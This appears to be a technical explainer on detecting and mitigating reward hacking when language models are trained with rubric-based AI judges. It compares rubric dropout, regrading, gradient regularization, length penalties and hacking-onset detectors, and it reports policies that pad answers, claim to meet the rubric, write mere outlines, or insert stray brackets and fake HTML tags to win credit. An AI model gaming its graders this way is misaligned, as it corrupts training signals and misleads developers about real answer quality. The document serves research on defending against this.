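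reward = (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria avoided) / total weight

The rubric for the ice question had 13 points, and the short and padded answers each earned 10. Suppose the developer adds 4 points for avoiding false statements and 3 for avoiding needless repetition. The short answer now gets 17 of 20 points, or 0.85, and the padded one gets 14, or 0.70. An empty answer would get 0.35 because it avoids both faults, so negative criteria shouldn't make up too much of the total.

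If the judge already grades the whole rubric in one call, the only extra work is writing the negative criteria. There is little evidence that they help, though. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on rubrics without negative weights and list targeted negative criteria as a next step. Negative criteria also don't penalize false statements that the judge fails to recognize as false.

### Rubric dropout

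A fixed rubric lets a policy earn reward from the same easy criteria at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. It scores all answers in a group on the same subset, since otherwise one might score higher only because it drew easier criteria.

Dropping half the criteria at random doesn't change which answers score higher on average, but it adds noise to the scores. The noise is largest for an answer whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion, so a trick that satisfies a single criterion should be harder to learn. The paper offers this explanation as motivation, not as an established mechanism.

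The table shows the reference judge's scores, in percent, for Qwen3-8B on health and science benchmarks that the policy didn't train on.

| Criteria dropped | Health, best | Health, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best checkpoint would have given 67.5, ten points more than continuing to train with dropout. Choosing the best of many noisy checks inflates that score somewhat, but not by ten points. Dropout is therefore a poor substitute for a stopping rule, though it reduces the harm from stopping late.

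The health gains may also be due to chance. Two health training runs of Qwen3-4B with half the criteria dropped averaged 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The science gains for the 8B model are larger than the difference between those two runs, but they come from single runs.

Rubrics often state one requirement several times. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear in only 12.5% of steps. Block dropout removes such criteria together, so the requirement disappears in 50% of steps. Runs with block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than runs with ordinary dropout in six comparisons. For the health runs with the 4B model, the comparison used the later run of each kind. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

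Neither version needs extra judge calls, though block dropout requires grouping the criteria beforehand. If the judge's scores favor long answers on every criterion, any subset of criteria will still reward length. Dropout also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

### Regrading without credit for an answer's claims

*OPD Before RL* (October 2026) searched 4,096 of a policy's answers for key phrases and flagged 3,082 that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. The same judge then regraded the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion. Their scores fell by an average of 0.54 points, which lowered the mean across all answers from 0.83 to 0.42. Removing credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading lowered the overall mean to 0.40.

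A second policy had learned from a teacher model's token probabilities before reinforcement learning, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. This small drop is weak evidence that the stricter prompt doesn't lower the scores of honest answers, because the search flagged just 1.7% of this policy's answers and the rest kept their old scores. Regrading a random sample of unflagged answers would be a better check.

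Phrase searches also miss new tricks. In another run, the policy wrote outlines of answers, with lines such as one saying to provide a quantitative example, and the judge gave them credit. Finding these required searching for answers with at least five bullet points that began with words like "Discuss" or "Provide". Regrading then lowered the mean score from 0.68 to 0.36.

Each flagged answer needs a second, longer grading. Regrading removes credit given for content that is missing from the answer, but not credit for true and relevant material that the reader didn't need. The study used regrading to check finished answers, so its effect as a training reward is unknown.

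### Staying near the starting model, or away from sharp peaks

The traditional safeguard is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence is the average of ln(p/p₀) over the policy's answers, where p and p₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give an answer. Penalising this divergence requires running the starting model on every answer, and it can slow useful learning as well as reward hacking. The penalty is also a weak defence against padding, because the starting model usually already assigns high probability to stock phrases.

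Gradient regularization takes a different approach. The gradient records how the average reward would change with a small change in each of the policy's parameters. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use

objective = average reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

This steers training away from sharp peaks, where a tiny change in the policy changes the reward a lot. A few extra brackets hardly change the quality of a solution, so if they make the score jump, the judge is probably wrong. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions instead of text, so the experiments matter more.

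Ackermann and colleagues trained small models on school mathematics. The reward came either from a small judge that saw the correct answer and gave scores from 1 to 5, or from a program that checked the answer and its format. These are the percentages of test problems solved:

| Reward | Policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
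| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

Without a penalty, the 1.5B policy almost completely lost the ability to solve the problems. Policies learned to confuse the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. Gradient regularization did best in every comparison, but training with the judge still gave worse results than training with the program.

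In a related experiment, the method lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step became about 1% longer. Choosing γ also requires additional trial runs.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method may favour a flat region where the reward is wrong. A preference for length may well create such a region, because the score can rise gradually as an answer grows, with no sharp peak to avoid. The size of the gradient rose when hacking began in the unregularized run, and logging it adds almost no overhead, but for the same reason it might not reveal a slow drift towards longer answers.

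### Length penalties

A length penalty in the reward changes what the policy learns to write, whereas a regression can correct only finished scores. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs from 2025 that add a length term to the reward. DAPO's penalty increases as an answer approaches a length limit. With a limit of 400 words and a margin of 100, an answer of up to 300 words receives no penalty, one of 350 words receives half the penalty and one over 400 receives all of it. Kimi k1.5 scores each answer's length relative to the shortest and longest answers in its group. L1 penalizes the distance from a target length, and LC-R1 gives its bonus for brevity only to correct answers.

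Adding a simple bonus for brevity to the reward lets a policy earn more reward by writing less, even if the answer gets worse. In tests by Li and colleagues, this kind of term shortened answers quickly and lowered the task reward at every strength they tried. Limiting the bonus to correct answers avoids rewarding short but wrong ones, but a judge's score has no clear boundary between correct and incorrect.

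Their own method, GR³, multiplies the reward instead:

new reward = reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

With α at 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one of twice that length keeps 60% and one of half that length keeps 86%. An answer with a reward of 0 gains nothing from being short. The rewards must not be negative, or the penalty would favour longer answers.

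Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on scores from a learned reward model. Ordinary GRPO raised its Arena-Hard score from 66.6 to 85.8, while its answers grew from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. When trained with GR³, it scored 85.9 on Arena-Hard, using 1,377 tokens, and 44.1 on AlpacaEval.

Multiplying rewards by a length penalty can still cause training to discourage a good answer when the scores are close. Suppose three answers of 600, 300 and 300 words score 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78. GR³ with α at 0.33 changes their rewards to 0.55, 0.64 and 0.63. The answer that scored highest is now below the group's average reward, while the one that scored lowest is above it.

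GR³ often changes the sign of an answer's advantage when a judge provides the scores. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, applied GR³ to saved groups of answers. The sign changed for 18.6% of advantages with a rubric judge and 11.5% with a judge that gave one overall score. When they converted the same scores to yes-or-no rewards, the sign changed for fewer than 1%.

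Their alternative, QGLAS, calculates the advantages from the scores alone and then adds a bonus:

new advantage = advantage + λ × shortness

Only answers with a positive advantage can receive the bonus, and no advantage changes sign. Shortness runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far an answer falls below the average length of the positive-advantage answers. The bonus's strength, λ, shrinks when those answers' scores are far apart, so brevity counts most when they are similar in quality.

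Training Qwen3-4B on a reward model's scores raised its average on three benchmarks from 20.5 to 32.0. QGLAS reached 32.3 and GR³ reached 29.2, both with about a third fewer tokens. When a rubric judge supplied the reward, QGLAS cut the length by 28% and left the average at 27.0. QGLAS seems to have scored higher than GR³ partly because it prevents advantages from changing sign. When Weng and colleagues set each reversed GR³ advantage to zero, the share of the training gain that GR³ kept rose from about 76% to 87%.

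Li and colleagues found no such loss with GR³. Ordinary training had doubled answer length in their experiments, compared with an 11% increase in those by Weng and colleagues, so there was probably more padding to remove. Li and colleagues' token counts also include the model's reasoning, so they don't show how much shorter the text shown to the reader became.

Neither method needs extra judge calls, but developers need trial runs to choose how strongly to apply each one. QGLAS uses the judge's scores to decide which answers to reinforce, so if the 600-word answer leads by 0.02 only because of its padding, QGLAS still reinforces it. GR³ happens to correct this error. A developer whose judge fails the padding test should fix or replace the judge before relying on QGLAS. Neither method corrects a judge's preference for headings, flattery or confident wording.

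### Reading the log and stopping

In this invented run, the developer checks the policy every 50 steps, with a length budget of 300 words. The developer decides in advance to stop the run if the reference score is below its best at two checks in a row, and by at least 0.02 at the second, while the training reward keeps rising.

| Step | Training reward | Reference score | Median length (words) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
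| 0 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 150 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 170 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 195 |
| 150 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 230 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 280 |
| 250 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 350 |
| 300 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 430 |

Training stops at step 300. The reference score peaked at step 200, and the drop of 0.01 at step 250 could have been noise. The gap between the two scores would have been a poor stopping rule by itself, because it had grown from 0.02 to 0.12 by step 150, when the policy was still improving.

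The developer should keep the checkpoint from step 200 or possibly step 150. Answers grew from 230 to 280 words between steps 150 and 200, or 0.28 doublings. If the padding test showed that the reference judge adds 0.03 points each time length doubles, the extra length explains 0.009 of the 0.01-point gain. In that case, the step 150 checkpoint is the better choice unless people prefer the answers from step 200.

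A narrowing spread of rewards within groups can be another warning sign. In *OPD Before RL*, all eight answers received full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups late in the hacked run, so the rubric score no longer distinguished between them. An increase in such groups is a good reason to read some of the answers.

Reference judges are expensive, which limits how often a developer can use them to check training. In *Rubric Dropout*, the reference judge cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so it graded only a test set, once every 20 steps.

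### Two detectors that need no reference judge

The self-internalization gap uses the policy's own probabilities. Mahmoud and colleagues show the policy the rubric and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in view and without it:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without rubric − log-probability per token with rubric)

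Suppose the averages are −0.80 without the rubric and −0.50 with it, a gap of −0.30. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.60, the gap shrinks to −0.10, because the policy's default answers are now closer to those it would give if it could see the rubric.

Within each of the four main Scale AI training runs, the gap and the reference score had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97. That is partly because both rise early in training, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the reference score, while the training reward peaked at or near the end. A hundred steps is four checkpoints, so the gap is more useful for deciding when to take a closer look than for choosing the exact checkpoint.

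Each check requires 3,000 new answers but no outside judge. The gap can't detect anything the rubric omits. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained medical model.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches the training log for the onset of hacking, and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which a policy had exploited a known bias. The agent receives prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the clean reward or the added bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a trick the policy may be using, runs Python code to measure how common the trick is, and narrows down the step at which it became established.

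The table compares its estimates with those from a general coding agent that uses the same language model and those from a simple monitor that reads a few answers at fixed steps.

| Added bias | Reference onset | Log-reading agent | General coding agent | Simple monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tone (HealthBench) | 68 | 75 | 91 | missed |
| Words (HealthBench) | 91 | 86 | 96 | missed |
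| Words (VerInstruct) | 116 | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Format (VerInstruct) | 301 | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Self-praise (HealthBench) | 460 | 454 | 474 | missed |
| Self-praise (VerInstruct) | 478 | 482 | 490 | 332 |

The log-reading agent's errors add up to 120 steps, against 198 for the general agent. The whole difference comes from one run, the word preference on VerInstruct. Without that run, the totals are 104 for the log-reading agent and 94 for the general agent, so the specialized tools may add little. Both agents did clearly better than the monitor, which missed three runs, probably because a gradual change in style is hard to see in isolated answers.

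All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. The agent also read the logs after training had finished, when it could compare early answers with fully hacked ones. An alarm running during training would have less evidence. None of the added biases concerned length, which a developer can simply count.

### When the reference judge likes long answers too

The stopping rule can miss drift towards length when both judges favor longer answers. Suppose a policy's answers double in length without getting better, and the training judge adds 0.05 points per doubling while the reference judge adds 0.04. Both scores rise, the gap between them changes by only 0.01 points, and the rule never triggers.

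In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the policy that had exploited the tone bonus did worse on HealthBench than the one trained on the clean reward, but the two scored almost the same (10.7 and 10.6) on Arena-Hard, where a language model is the judge. They suspect that the Arena-Hard judge is biased towards some of the traits the reward-hacking models had learned to produce.

A reference judge from another model family may still share the training judge's preferences, so the padding test has to include the reference judge. The best choice is a judge that ignores padding or slightly penalizes it, because padding then can't raise that judge's scores.

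People can favour long answers too, so the most useful human check compares answers of similar length. The developer samples several answers to each prompt from an early and a late checkpoint, then pairs early answers with late ones that differ in length by no more than about 10%. People who know the subject choose the better answer in each pair without knowing which checkpoint produced it. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a 60% preference for one checkpoint is barely distinguishable from an even split.

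If the late checkpoint's answers win, the policy has learned something besides length. If neither side wins but the reference judge clearly prefers the late checkpoint, the judge's preference probably comes from length. The length-matched answers are unusual, because they tend to be the longest from the early checkpoint and the shortest from the late one. So people should also compare some ordinary pairs, to show whether readers want answers as long as the policy now writes.
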